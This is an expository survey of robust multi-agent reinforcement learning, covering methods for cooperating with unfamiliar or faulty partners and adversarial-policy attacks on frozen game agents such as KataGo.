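Adding a stronger opponent can change a result obtained against a chosen set of opponents. In a game where DiffFP's agents must reach a hidden goal without leading an adversary to it, the SACFP adversary won only 10 of 100 games. When Karthikeyan and Pant trained the same kind of adversary with a larger population, its performance against DiffFP improved by 90%.

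## Cooperating with unfamiliar, faulty or hostile partners

In a competitive game, an opponent gains by exploiting an agent's weaknesses, so training against strong opponents teaches the agent to defend itself. In a cooperative task, a partner that exposes a weakness also lowers its own reward. Partners in self-play therefore learn to avoid each other's weaknesses, which may become apparent only when an agent works with an unfamiliar partner.

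### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

Zero-shot coordination means working well with a new partner without practicing together first. Researchers usually assume the two agents learned separately but with the same algorithm, so they look for algorithms whose separate runs produce compatible agents.

Suppose the matching game has a third action, c, which gives each player 0.8 when both choose it. Self-play learns a or b, because matching on either gives 1. If each is equally likely, two agents from separate runs match half the time and average 0.5. An agent that treats a and b as interchangeable cannot predict which one a stranger will pick, so it chooses c, and two such agents score 0.8 each. Other-play, which Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains agents to avoid conventions that, like choosing a over b, rest on arbitrary labels. But an agent that plays c scores nothing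 with a partner that learned a, so the benefit depends on the partner having learned the same way.

Ad hoc teamwork is the broader problem of working with teammates of any origin, such as people or programs from another company. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) lists three usual assumptions: the teammates have not agreed on a strategy beforehand, the designer controls only their own agent and its copies, and everyone's goals overlap at least in part. One of its examples is a surgical robot that must assist surgeons with different habits and expertise.

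### Why a worst-case partner teaches nothing

In adversarial training, an agent prepares for bad partners by learning the task while an adversary learns to minimise its payoff. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) shows how this fails, using an example that amounts to the matching game plus one harmful action, x. Both players receive the payoff shown.

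| | Partner plays a | Partner plays b | Partner plays x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays a | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Agent plays b | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Because the adversary always plays x, the agent earns −1 whatever it does and has nothing to learn. As in toy Hanabi, every policy has the same guaranteed minimum.

Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage, meaning that the training objective makes an agent act against its own interest in the underlying game. They observed it in STORM, a game where two agents collect red and green coins and earn a reward when they meet and show the same colour. The adversary learned to collect no coins, and the agent trained with it finished with a reward of zero.

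Sabotage also affects attempts to create a varied population of partners. Adversarial diversity, for example, rewards agents for scoring high with their own partner and low with other agents' partners. In a cramped Overcooked kitchen, it produced agents that scored 240 with their own partner and 1.25 with others. The second score was low because the agents blocked the plate dispenser when they met a stranger, so nobody could serve a dish, and not because the two sides had incompatible ways of cooking. CoMeDi is a later method intended to prevent sabotage, but its agents scored 220 with their own partner and 2 with others for the same reason.

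CoMeDi tries to stop agents from noticing whether they are with their usual partner. Lauffer and colleagues show with another small game why this is not enough:

| | Partner plays c | Partner plays d | Partner plays e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays a | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Agent plays b | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Two pairs could learn (a, c) and (b, e). Each pair earns 1, and players who swap partners earn 0. Suppose the partner in the first pair switches from c to d. That pair now earns 0.9, and a stranger who plays b with this partner earns −1. If the training objective adds a quarter of a point for each point that strangers lose, the switch adds 0.25 and subtracts only 0.1. The partner therefore learns d, although c earns more with everybody. It doesn't need to recognise strangers, because it always plays d.

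### Limiting the adversary to rational behaviour

Lauffer and colleagues' remedy is to allow only adversaries that would be a best response to somebody. If O is the adversary's objective, such as minimising the agent's payoff, the adversary chooses its policy σ to

maximise O(π, σ), subject to σ being a best response to at least one policy π′

In the first table, the adversary may play a, the best response to a partner who plays a, or b, the best response to a partner who plays b. It may also mix the two, since any mixture is a best response to a partner who mixes evenly. It may never play x, which leaves the original matching game, where an even mix of a and b guarantees 1/2.

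In a two-player zero-sum game, this restriction changes nothing, because the opponent that hurts the agent most is already playing a best response to it. In other games, the restriction can still allow some harmful partners. In Chicken, for example, going straight is the best response to a driver who swerves, so the rational adversary always goes straight and the agent learns to swerve, as it would under maximin play.

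Checking directly whether a neural network's policy is a best response to some other policy would be very difficult. Rational Policy Gradient (RPG) gets around this by adding another agent, the manipulator. The adversary practises with the manipulator and learns only to earn as much as it can. The manipulator wants the adversary to hurt the original agent, but it can achieve this only by changing what the adversary learns. Each update has four steps:

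1. A copy of the adversary practises with the manipulator and takes one or more learning steps towards a higher payoff for itself.
2. The copy plays with the original agent.
3. The manipulator works out how a change in its own policy would have changed the copy's learning, and adjusts its policy so that the agent would have earned less.
4. The real adversary takes one learning step with the manipulator.

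For example, if the agent always plays a, the manipulator plays b so that the adversary learns to play b. The adversary also trains a little with the agent itself. Otherwise, the manipulator could succeed by leaving the adversary unprepared for the situations it meets with the agent, which would again produce useless behaviour. The designer discards the manipulator after training.

With RPG, adversarial diversity scored 240 in the cramped kitchen with both familiar partners and strangers. This suggests that the kitchen allows very little real variety, and that the earlier differences came from sabotage. In the original STORM game, however, RPG found two incompatible habits, with one agent collecting red coins first and the other green. When these agents played together, they responded to the mismatch by switching to a common colour, which earned them part of the reward.

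To test robustness, Lauffer and colleagues trained agents with several methods, using five random seeds for each, and then paired them. In a kitchen where one cook has to pass ingredients to the other, self-play agents often scored close to zero with agents trained by other methods. Agents trained with the diversity version of RPG scored nearly perfectly with any partner when they received the ingredients. In two kitchens that were more complicated, they did much better with one another than self-play agents did.

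Results are less favourable when researchers search for the worst partner. In a version of STORM where agents can't see each other's position, Lauffer and colleagues trained new rational adversaries against agents that had already finished training. They used one attack to lower the agent's payoff and another to raise its regret, by looking for a partner with whom this agent would do badly but a different agent would do well.

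| Training method | Payoff in training | Payoff-lowering attack | Regret-raising attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| RPG, diversity version | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| RPG, adversarial training | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| RPG, regret version | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The first attack almost completely missed the self-play agent's weakness. Relying on it would have put the agent's minimum at 0.96 instead of 0.16. The diversity version, which had worked very well with unfamiliar partners in the kitchen, was nearly as weak here, perhaps because agents that can't see their partner have little chance to adapt. The regret version had by far the highest minimum.

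RPG aims to guarantee a minimum level of performance with all rational partners, but Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that training achieves this, or even that the adversaries end up rational. The set of rational partners also leaves out ordinary carelessness, since a clumsy partner may take actions that are not optimal with any teammate. In their experiments, training with adversarial diversity took about twice as long as self-play, and adding manipulators roughly tripled that time.

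### Training against the least favourable mix of partners

Villin and colleagues avoid the search for an adversary by starting from a fixed population of partners. A common approach gives each partner equal weight during training, which optimises the average over that population. They instead let an imaginary opponent, "nature", choose the weights after the idea of minimax-Bayes decision theory. If β(σ) is the weight on scenario σ, the agent's policy solves

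max over π of [min over β of Σ β(σ) · u(π, σ)]

A scenario specifies which partners the agent meets and how many of the players are copies of the agent, since a deployed agent may well end up working with copies of itself. Nature can put all its weight on the worst scenario, so the solution is the policy with the highest worst-case performance over the population. This guarantee also holds for any mixture of the scenarios.

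The training algorithm, gradient descent-ascent, starts with equal weights on all scenarios. At each step, it measures the agent's payoff in each scenario, moves weight towards those with low payoffs and improves the policy a little under the new weights. Copies of the agent use slightly older versions of its policy to give the agent a steadier target.

If the population contained a partner like the one who always plays x, nature would put all its weight on that partner and learning would still stop. Villin and colleagues therefore assume that with every partner, at least two of the agent's policies earn different payoffs. Their alternative is to let nature maximise regret, as MAESTRO does, so that it puts no weight on a partner with whom all policies earn the same payoff. But the designer then has to train a separate best response for each scenario.

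Villin and colleagues also claim that this game has a value, as a two-player zero-sum game does. Their proof treats the payoff of a mixed policy as the average payoff of its deterministic parts, which is correct with fixed partners but not when the agent meets its own copies. In the matching game, two copies that always play a earn 1, and so do two that always play b, but two copies that mix evenly and independently earn only 1/2. The maximin policy still has the highest minimum payoff over the population by definition, but the usual arguments that training will find it no longer apply.

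The guarantee extends, in a weaker form, to partners outside the population. If every new partner is within a distance ε of one in the population, the agent loses at most

ε · T² · M / 2

where T is the number of steps and M the largest reward in a single step. Here distance adds up the differences in action probabilities, taking the situation where they are largest. The T² makes this a loose bound. In a three-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs up to 5, Villin and colleagues tested partners within ε = 0.5. The bound allows a loss of 0.5 · 9 · 5/2 = 11.25, which is more than the agent's whole guaranteed minimum of 3. At ε = 0.1 the possible loss would be 2.25, and some of the guarantee would survive.

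The experimental results were much better than the bound. The training population had nine policies, including always cooperating, always defecting and tit-for-tat. The table shows results with 512 new partners.

| Training method | Average payoff | Minimum payoff | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Equal weights | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
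| Self-play | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |
| Fictitious play | 6.33 | 0.56 | 9.96 |

Mutual defection earns each player 1 per round, so nobody can earn more than 3 in total against a permanent defector. The maximin agent secures this score by defecting most of the time. When two copies of it meet and defect, each earns 3 instead of the 12 it would earn if both cooperated, a regret of 9. Nature had paired the agent with so many defectors during training that it never learned how to respond to a cooperative partner. Villin and colleagues acknowledge that another policy could probably match the agent's worst-case score and do better with other partners.

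They also trained agents for two Overcooked kitchens, where each soup is worth 20 points. The ten training partners had learned in small groups and differed in how much they cared about others' rewards and how strongly they avoided losses. Ten test partners were trained the same way with a different random seed.

| Training method | Minimum with training partners | Average with test partners | Minimum with test partners |
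|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 225.3 | 195.7 | 66.0 |
| Minimax regret | 144.3 | 172.2 | 65.1 |
| Equal weights | 96.8 | 151.4 | 33.6 |
| Fictitious play | 0.2 | 152.2 | 16.7 |
| Self-play | 15.7 | 117.4 | 6.7 |

The maximin agent did best in every column, but its minimum fell from about eleven soups to about three with new partners created by the same process. A guarantee over ten partners is therefore little evidence of how an agent will do with another one. On Melting Pot, a public set of test scenarios, the maximin agent's minimum was 224.9.

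Part of the advantage seems to come from faster learning. Training with equal weights optimises the average over the training scenarios, so it should score highest on that measure, but it averaged 209.7 and the maximin agent averaged 266.9. Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing weights act as a curriculum. The gap might be smaller with longer training.

### Keeping the adversary close to the real partner

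Strategically Risk-Averse Policy Optimization (SRPO), the algorithm of Qu and colleagues, needs neither a population nor a manipulator. It approximates the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium by giving each agent i its own adversary φᵢ, who takes the partner's place during training. The two have these objectives:

- Agent: maximise u(πᵢ, φᵢ) + η · H(πᵢ)
- Adversary: minimise u(πᵢ, φᵢ) + (1/τ) · KL(φᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

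The second term penalises the adversary for behaving differently from the real partner, whose policy is π₋ᵢ. If the real partner nearly always helps, an adversary that doesn't help receives a large penalty, which limits sabotage. As the partner improves during training, the adversary has to improve too.

This method suits tasks in which effort is costly, because ordinary training often ends with one agent free-riding. The adversary can reduce its effort, so a free-rider learns to do some of the work itself. Qu and colleagues' theorem on free-riding also gives a rate: no equilibrium has a difference in effort costs above δ once

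τ > C/δ²

where C depends on the game and the entropy weight η. To halve the permitted difference, a designer may need four times as much risk aversion.

Their main baseline is independent PPO, in which each agent treats the others as part of its surroundings and learns with proximal policy optimisation, a common policy gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update. Both methods had the same number of interactions with each environment.

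The first test was a simplified Overcooked kitchen. The team earns 1 for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in the pot, while each agent loses 0.2 for every move and 2 for a collision. Independent PPO always produced a worker and a free-rider. When Qu and colleagues paired agents from different runs, two free-riders sometimes met and accomplished little. SRPO agents shared the work, scored higher with their training partners and scored just as well with new ones. Free-riding disappeared once τ passed a threshold, and SRPO kept its advantage across several orders of magnitude of τ. Adding more entropy to independent PPO did not solve the problem.

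In Tag, SRPO scored slightly lower than independent PPO with its training partners. With a new chaser or a new runner, independent PPO's score fell sharply, while SRPO's hardly changed. In the kitchen, SRPO's robustness did not lower its score with training partners.

To test larger teams, Qu and colleagues used four-player Hanabi with a reduced deck of three colours and three ranks. All players shared one policy during training, and a single adversary replaced a randomly chosen player. In the test, two players used a policy from one training run and two used a policy from another. SRPO's scores were again more stable than independent PPO's.

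The last experiment, which Qu and colleagues describe as a proof of concept, used small language models. Two models each solved a school mathematics problem independently, then received each other's reasoning and revised their answers in two more rounds. The table shows how often both models finished with the correct answer, for pairs of different sizes trained with the same method. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

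| Pair of models | Independent PPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.605 | 0.622 |
| 0.5 and 3 | 0.651 | 0.686 |
| 0.5 and 4 | 0.846 | 0.873 |
| 0.6 and 3 | 0.573 | 0.616 |
| 0.6 and 4 | 0.711 | 0.848 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.709 | 0.732 |

SRPO was better for every pair, but only one pair gained more than five percentage points. When the partner was an untuned model from another family, SRPO raised the trained model's own accuracy by 1.6 to 8.4 points.

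The scores partly measure how readily a weak model adopts a strong one's answer. The smallest SRPO model was right only 40.5% of the time with the untuned partner, but it and the largest model were both right 87.3% of the time when paired, probably because the smallest model copied the largest one's answers. Copying helps when the partner is reliable, but the experiment included no deliberately misleading partners, with whom it would hurt.

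SRPO only approximates the equilibrium and its guarantee, and the guarantee weakens as partners differ more from the training partner, so the practical evidence for SRPO is its test scores. It scored better than ordinary independent training, but Qu and colleagues did not compare it with RPG, minimax-Bayes training or a good population method.

### Guarantees against coalitions and faulty players

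Computer scientists faced a similar problem earlier, in networks where some machines fail or are controlled by an attacker. Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern explain in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* that work on fault tolerance divides machines into good and bad and assumes a limit on the number of bad ones, often a third or a half of the total. Game theory, by contrast, assumes that every player follows its own interests.

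*Distributed computing meets game theory* (Abraham, Dolev et al., 2006) combines the two views. An equilibrium is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players can change its policies together in a way that benefits any of its members. It is t-immune if no group of up to t players can lower anyone else's payoff, whatever they do and for whatever reason. A (k,t)-robust equilibrium has both properties and also withstands k self-interested players colluding with t malicious ones.

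The slides *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* use a bargaining game to show that an equilibrium can be resilient without being immune. Each of n agents can stay to bargain or go home. If all stay, each gets 2. Anyone who goes home gets 1, and anyone who stays gets 0 if somebody else leaves. Everyone staying is k-resilient for every k below n, because the members of a coalition that leaves get 1 each instead of 2. But if a single agent goes home by mistake, all the others get 0, so the equilibrium is not even 1-immune.

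Everyone going home is also an equilibrium. It is immune to any number of deviating players, since an agent at home gets 1 whatever the others do. However, each agent gets half as much as in the other equilibrium, and they could improve on this only if the whole group acted together.

Immunity guarantees that an agent's payoff never falls below its equilibrium payoff as long as at most t other players deviate, regardless of how they behave or what they want. The agent's vulnerability to them is therefore zero. Subgame stability, which MacQueen and Wright used for games that split into pairs, allows any number of players to deviate but only bounds the agent's loss.

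Many games have no such equilibrium with a good payoff. In secret sharing, players hold pieces of a secret and can recover it by combining them. Abraham and colleagues found k-resilient equilibria for this problem, provided that each player prefers to learn the secret. They extended the results to cover up to t players with unexpected preferences. They also found that players can replace a trusted mediator by talking to one another if there are more than 3(k + t) players, so protection against one self-interested and one malicious player takes at least seven players.

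A designer who knows more about the faults can get a better guarantee. *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (2021) considers agreement protocols in which faulty players can only stop working, rather than behave arbitrarily. Under this restriction, a (k,t)-robust protocol becomes (k + t, t)-robust, so it withstands coalitions of up to k + t self-interested players instead of k.

### Choosing when a teammate fails

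A protocol's designer can often prove immunity, but a robot team that learns its behaviour has to practise with failures. If a teammate fails all the time, the others may learn to rely on nobody. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, therefore make failures costly to the adversary. Their method, MARTA, adds two learners to the team:

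- The Switcher decides at each step whether a teammate should fail, and which one. It tries to lower the team's reward but pays a cost c for each failure.
- The Adversary controls the failing teammate. It acts either at random, like a broken sensor or motor, or so as to do the most damage.

If c is 2, the Switcher causes a failure that would lower the team's return by 5 but not one that would lower it by 1. When c is close to zero, the Switcher gains from causing failures almost everywhere, and the team becomes overcautious. If c is hard to choose, the designer can instead give the Switcher a fixed number of failures. In Traffic Junction, where vehicles must cross without colliding, the Switcher learned to concentrate failures at intersections and where vehicles enter or leave.

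Mguni and colleagues prove that the game between the team and the Switcher has a unique minimax value, and that their learning rule converges when the algorithm stores a separate value for every situation or uses a linear approximation. The team's policy is then the best one against the worst failures whose harm to the team outweighs the Switcher's penalty for causing them. These proofs don't cover the neural networks used in the experiments.

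Those experiments added MARTA to QMIX, a standard algorithm for teams, and tested the result with failing teammates. The average reward rose by 11.1% in Traffic Junction, 21.4% in a pursuit game and 44.6% in level-based foraging. In StarCraft battles it rose by 114.9% with three units and 9.3% with eight, probably because a small team depends more on each unit. The figures come from three random seeds and use each method's best checkpoint, so they may somewhat overstate the gains.

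Comparisons with other ways of inducing failures are more informative about the Switcher. MARTA did much better than a version with random failures. It did about as well as EIR, an earlier robust method, when the same teammate failed every time. When any teammate could fail at any step, MARTA did better in all four environments. However, Mguni and colleagues designed it for breakdowns, whereas a hostile teammate may behave sensibly for a while and then mislead the others.

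### Adversaries with unknown goals

An attacker who takes over a robot may want to steal goods, delay one delivery or avoid detection, not necessarily to ruin the team's work. Kazari and Dán (2026) point out in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* that a defence against the most destructive attacker can be a poor response to attackers with these other goals. They model the situation as a Bayesian game, in which players hold beliefs about facts they can't observe, in this case which teammate is compromised, if any, and what the attacker wants.

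There are endlessly many possible goals, so Kazari and Dán sort attacks by the damage they do to an ordinary cooperative team, the reference team. If V is what the reference team earns under an attack, the attack's severity is

(Vmax − V)/(Vmax − Vmin)

where Vmax is the team's payoff without an attack and Vmin its payoff under the worst one. Suppose these are 100 and 20. An attack that leaves the reference team with 60 has a severity of 40/80, or 0.5. With four levels of equal width, it belongs to the second.

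The BATPAL method trains one adversary for each level. The level-two adversary does as much damage as it can to the team in training, but is limited to behaviour that would leave the reference team with between 60 and 80. The team therefore practises against both mild and severe attacks. A separate network uses observations of the play to estimate which teammate is compromised and how severely, and the team's policy uses this estimate.

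For a team that knows the victim and the level k out of K, Kazari and Dán prove a bound on regret:

regret ≤ (k/K) · (Vmax − Vmin)

In the example, a level-two attack causes a regret of at most 40, while a single worst-case level would allow 80. The reference team already meets the bound of 40, because a level-two attack by definition leaves it with at least 60 and no policy can earn more than 100. The bound therefore does not measure what the new training adds, which has to be tested in experiments.

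BATPAL and rival methods were tested against ten attacks in four environments. Four of the attacks came from BATPAL's own training, three came from the training of rival methods, and three were new to every method. The table gives each method's lowest score across the ten attacks, on a scale where 1 is the best. MAPPO is ordinary team training without protection, while EIR-MAPPO, Gen-Maxmin and RAP are robust methods.

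| Environment | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | Gen-Maxmin | RAP | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-based foraging | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Spreading out over landmarks | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| StarCraft, five units | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| StarCraft, ten units | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.37 |

BATPAL has the highest minimum score in every environment, even when the four attacks it trained on are excluded. It also lost little or nothing when no teammate was compromised, scoring between 0.98 and 1.00. Its minimum of 0.26 in foraging is low, but a team that had trained against that attack and knew it was coming scored only 0.35, so most of the loss was probably unavoidable.

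Gen-Maxmin shows the danger of preparing for a single worst case. In the five-unit battles, it won 64% of the time against the adversary from its own training but almost never against the adversary from RAP's training. Adversarial training can settle on an attack that is more damaging than similar attacks but not the most damaging overall, and the team then learns to stop only that attack.

In the five-unit battles, BATPAL won 72% of the time against a new attacker trained to minimise the team's reward, but only 33% without the team's estimate of the attack. A version trained with labels giving the true victim and severity level, instead of an estimate, won 34%. Kazari and Dán explain that the label describes how much damage an attack does, not how the attacker behaves, so a team that has learned to rely on exact labels can respond wrongly to an unfamiliar attack of the same severity.

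## Testing with trained adversaries and held-out populations

A team can learn to stop every attack it faces in training and still lose to a new one. To find such weaknesses, testers freeze the team's policies and either train an opponent to beat it or play it against agents it has never faced.

### Training an opponent against a frozen agent

Once the agent's policy π stops changing, the opponent can treat the agent as part of the environment, like the shuffling of the cards. If the opponent takes action b in situation s, the next situation is s′ with probability

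P(s′ | s, b) = Σₐ π(a | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

where T is the game's own rule for how the two actions lead to a new situation. The tester now has a problem with a single learner, and any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can search for the opponent policy that earns the most.

Suppose the search ends with the opponent policy σ̂. In a two-player zero-sum game, the worst possible opponent does at least as much damage as σ̂, so

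exploitability(π) ≥ v\* − u(π, σ̂)

The trained opponent therefore gives a lower bound on exploitability. For example, a rock-paper-scissors agent that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each has an exploitability of 1/4. A search that ends with "always paper" finds the full 1/4. A search that gets stuck on "always rock" only breaks even, and its bound of 0 holds for any policy. A successful attack proves the agent has a weakness, but a failed one shows only that this search, with this budget, didn't find any.

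### Exact and learned best responses

In small games, testers can compute a policy's most damaging opponent exactly. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does this with linear programming, and warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents that happen to exploit those opponents' particular flaws. *Approximate exploitability* reports that computing an exact best response to a policy stored as a table in Leduc poker takes 30 microseconds. Its own method, which trains an attacker that also searches ahead, took 150 seconds, or five million times as long, so learned attackers are useful only where the exact calculation is impossible.

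Small games also show that a match between two agents can greatly understate a policy's weaknesses. In Leduc poker, a policy trained with a standard policy gradient method lost 0.72 per game to a near-equilibrium policy. Against its worst-case opponents, it would lose 2.39 per game, averaged over both seats, which is slightly more than a random policy would lose against its own worst-case opponents.

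DeepMind's researchers also tried their attacker on three very simple players in a version of no-limit hold'em with a few bet sizes, where the true answer is known. They compared it with local best response, an older computer poker method that looks only a short way ahead and assumes only calls for the rest of the hand. The figures are in big blinds per game, added over both seats.

| Player under test | True figure | Found by trained attacker | Found by local best response |
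|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Each method misses about a third of one player's weakness. Local best response does well against the caller because its built-in assumption happens to be true of that player. It can do worse when given more bet sizes, even though it could ignore the extra ones.

In chess, the trained attacker failed completely against all but an early version of a program modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play system for board games. The program was far from perfect, since it couldn't beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5. The researchers think their attacker never won a game by chance, so it had nothing to learn from. A tester who saw only the attacker's failure might have thought the program was unbeatable.

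Exact solutions can expose errors in strong programs too. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compares AlphaZero-style agents with perfect play in Connect Four and Chomp, two games small enough to solve. The agents played well but made decisive mistakes early in the game, when they needed to preserve a winning position over many moves. These mistakes were not apparent from the agents' high win rates and smooth training curves.

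### Robots that win by falling over

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, were the first to attack agents in this way, using simulated robots. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Other researchers had trained both by self-play for at least 680 million steps. The new adversary took the blocker's place and trained for 20 million steps against the frozen runner, seeing its actions but not the inside of its network.

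The adversary won 86% of its games against the runner, compared with 47% for the ordinary blocker. It lay on the ground in contorted positions throughout, and the runner fell over without being touched. To test whether seeing the adversary was making the runner fall, Gleave and colleagues fixed the runner's input for the opponent's position at a typical starting value. This "masked" runner won 99% of its games against the adversary, but did much worse than before against the ordinary blocker.

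The adversary had found particular positions that the runner handled badly. Unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to cause the failure, since opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games against the same runner.

The attack's success varied by game and victim. In a sumo game between humanoids, where a player that falls over loses immediately, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. It beat one victim reliably but did worse than ordinary opponents against two others. The attack performed poorly with four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary having fewer joint positions to confuse its victim with, but four-legged robots also differ from humanoids in other ways, such as how easily they fall.

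Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runner, a new adversary won at least as often as the first. The new adversary lay down where the runner would trip over it, so the retraining did force the adversary to make physical contact.

### KataGo

These robots were not especially capable, so their weakness might have come from limited skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and they capture groups of each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo learns by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then examines possible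 continuations. Search is measured in visits per move, and with a few thousand, KataGo is far stronger than any human.

Wang and colleagues could query KataGo's network but not see its weights. Their adversary started from a random network, which would normally lose every game and learn nothing, as in the chess experiment. They avoided this by training it first against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moving to stronger ones whenever it won often enough. The adversary also learned to predict details such as who would own each point on the board, so it could learn even from lost games. During search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

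The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early. Under KataGo's training rules, the game ends when both players pass, and every stone still on the board counts, whereas human players would first remove stones that can't avoid capture. DeepMind's attacker had beaten a Go program in much the same way. One could reasonably dismiss both results as quirks of scoring.

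Wang and colleagues then blocked the trick with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against the modified program, so they trained another. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, and sometimes until the last move. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, a setting at which KataGo can take over an hour per move. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

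The adversary won without playing Go well, and human amateurs beat it easily. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from its games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer assistance.

### Defences that stopped only the old attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games at 32 visits. After further training against the new networks, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring of stones.

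Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One was nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns improving. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows their results alongside those of Wang and colleagues.

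| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

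In the new gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones to set up the recapture of one, but the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position. The adversary arranges the position so that this rescues one of its own dead groups. The attack took 6% as much computation as training KataGo, though it becomes less effective when KataGo searches more.

The other attacks all capture rings, which differ in size and shape in ways a human would find trivial. At 512 visits, the vision transformer even lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. The type of network is therefore not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that share its blind spots, but they don't rule out a more general problem with deep learning.

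Their nine-round experiment also shows most clearly that a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. One adversary trained against the final defender for 1,401 GPU days and won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. A second, with a different starting point, also failed at high visits. But the adversary from the ninth round won 42% of games against the same defender at 65,536 visits, even though more visits should make the defender harder to beat. The ninth-round adversary also beat defenders from three earlier rounds that had looked fairly robust against the adversaries trained to beat them.

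Even failed attacks can show that an agent now takes more computation to beat. Tseng and colleagues use the computation needed for an attack as one of their measures of robustness. In the nine-round experiment, attacks took 18 times as much computation as defences. Defending against an attack that stays the same takes little computation, and the researchers suggest that faster ways of finding varied attacks might eventually make full robustness possible.

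KataGo has continued to improve since then, and its training site announced a very strong new network in April 2026, but the site's updates don't mention any new defence against these attacks. The site's ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, so a network could top them while still losing to the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues cite one partial success by other researchers, who built a program combining convolutional and transformer layers and found it more robust on a set of cyclic positions, though still vulnerable.

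### Changing what the attacker controls

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that one group extended the attack from zero-sum games with a single opponent to general-sum games, and others extended it to cooperative teams. Gleave and colleagues had avoided such games because even the best possible policy may do badly in them. For example, a driver can't prevent every crash that another driver is determined to cause, so a low score against an adversary doesn't necessarily reveal a mistake.

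Attacks on teams usually take over one member. If the team then fails, the cause may be the adversary's strategy or the loss of a teammate. The neutral-agent study found that making one member act at random was enough to raise the failure rate sharply. Testers therefore need to compare the adversary with a randomly acting member, just as Gleave and colleagues needed random and limp opponents as baselines.

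Some attacks use powers that no ordinary opponent has. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies an adversary that removes some of a self-play agent's available actions. This tests robustness to a changed game, so a failure doesn't show that any legal opponent could win. Samvelyan's MADRID searches for situations that an agent handles badly, without training an opponent. Trained adversaries tend to settle on one weakness, and MADRID may reduce this problem by keeping a varied collection of such situations.

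### Why the minimax theorem still holds

The minimax theorem guarantees that Go has a policy that secures the value of the game. It doesn't guarantee that self-play with a neural network will find it. If a perfect player took black and white equally often, it would win at least half of its games on average against any opponent. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, KataGo averaged

0.027 − 0.973 = −0.946

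against the cyclic adversary at 4,096 visits. If the adversary played each colour equally often, KataGo's exploitability averaged over the two colours is therefore at least 0.946, when the highest possible figure is 1.

KataGo learns mainly from games against itself, where large rings of stones are rare, so it can improve steadily in self-play without ever correcting its evaluation of those rings.

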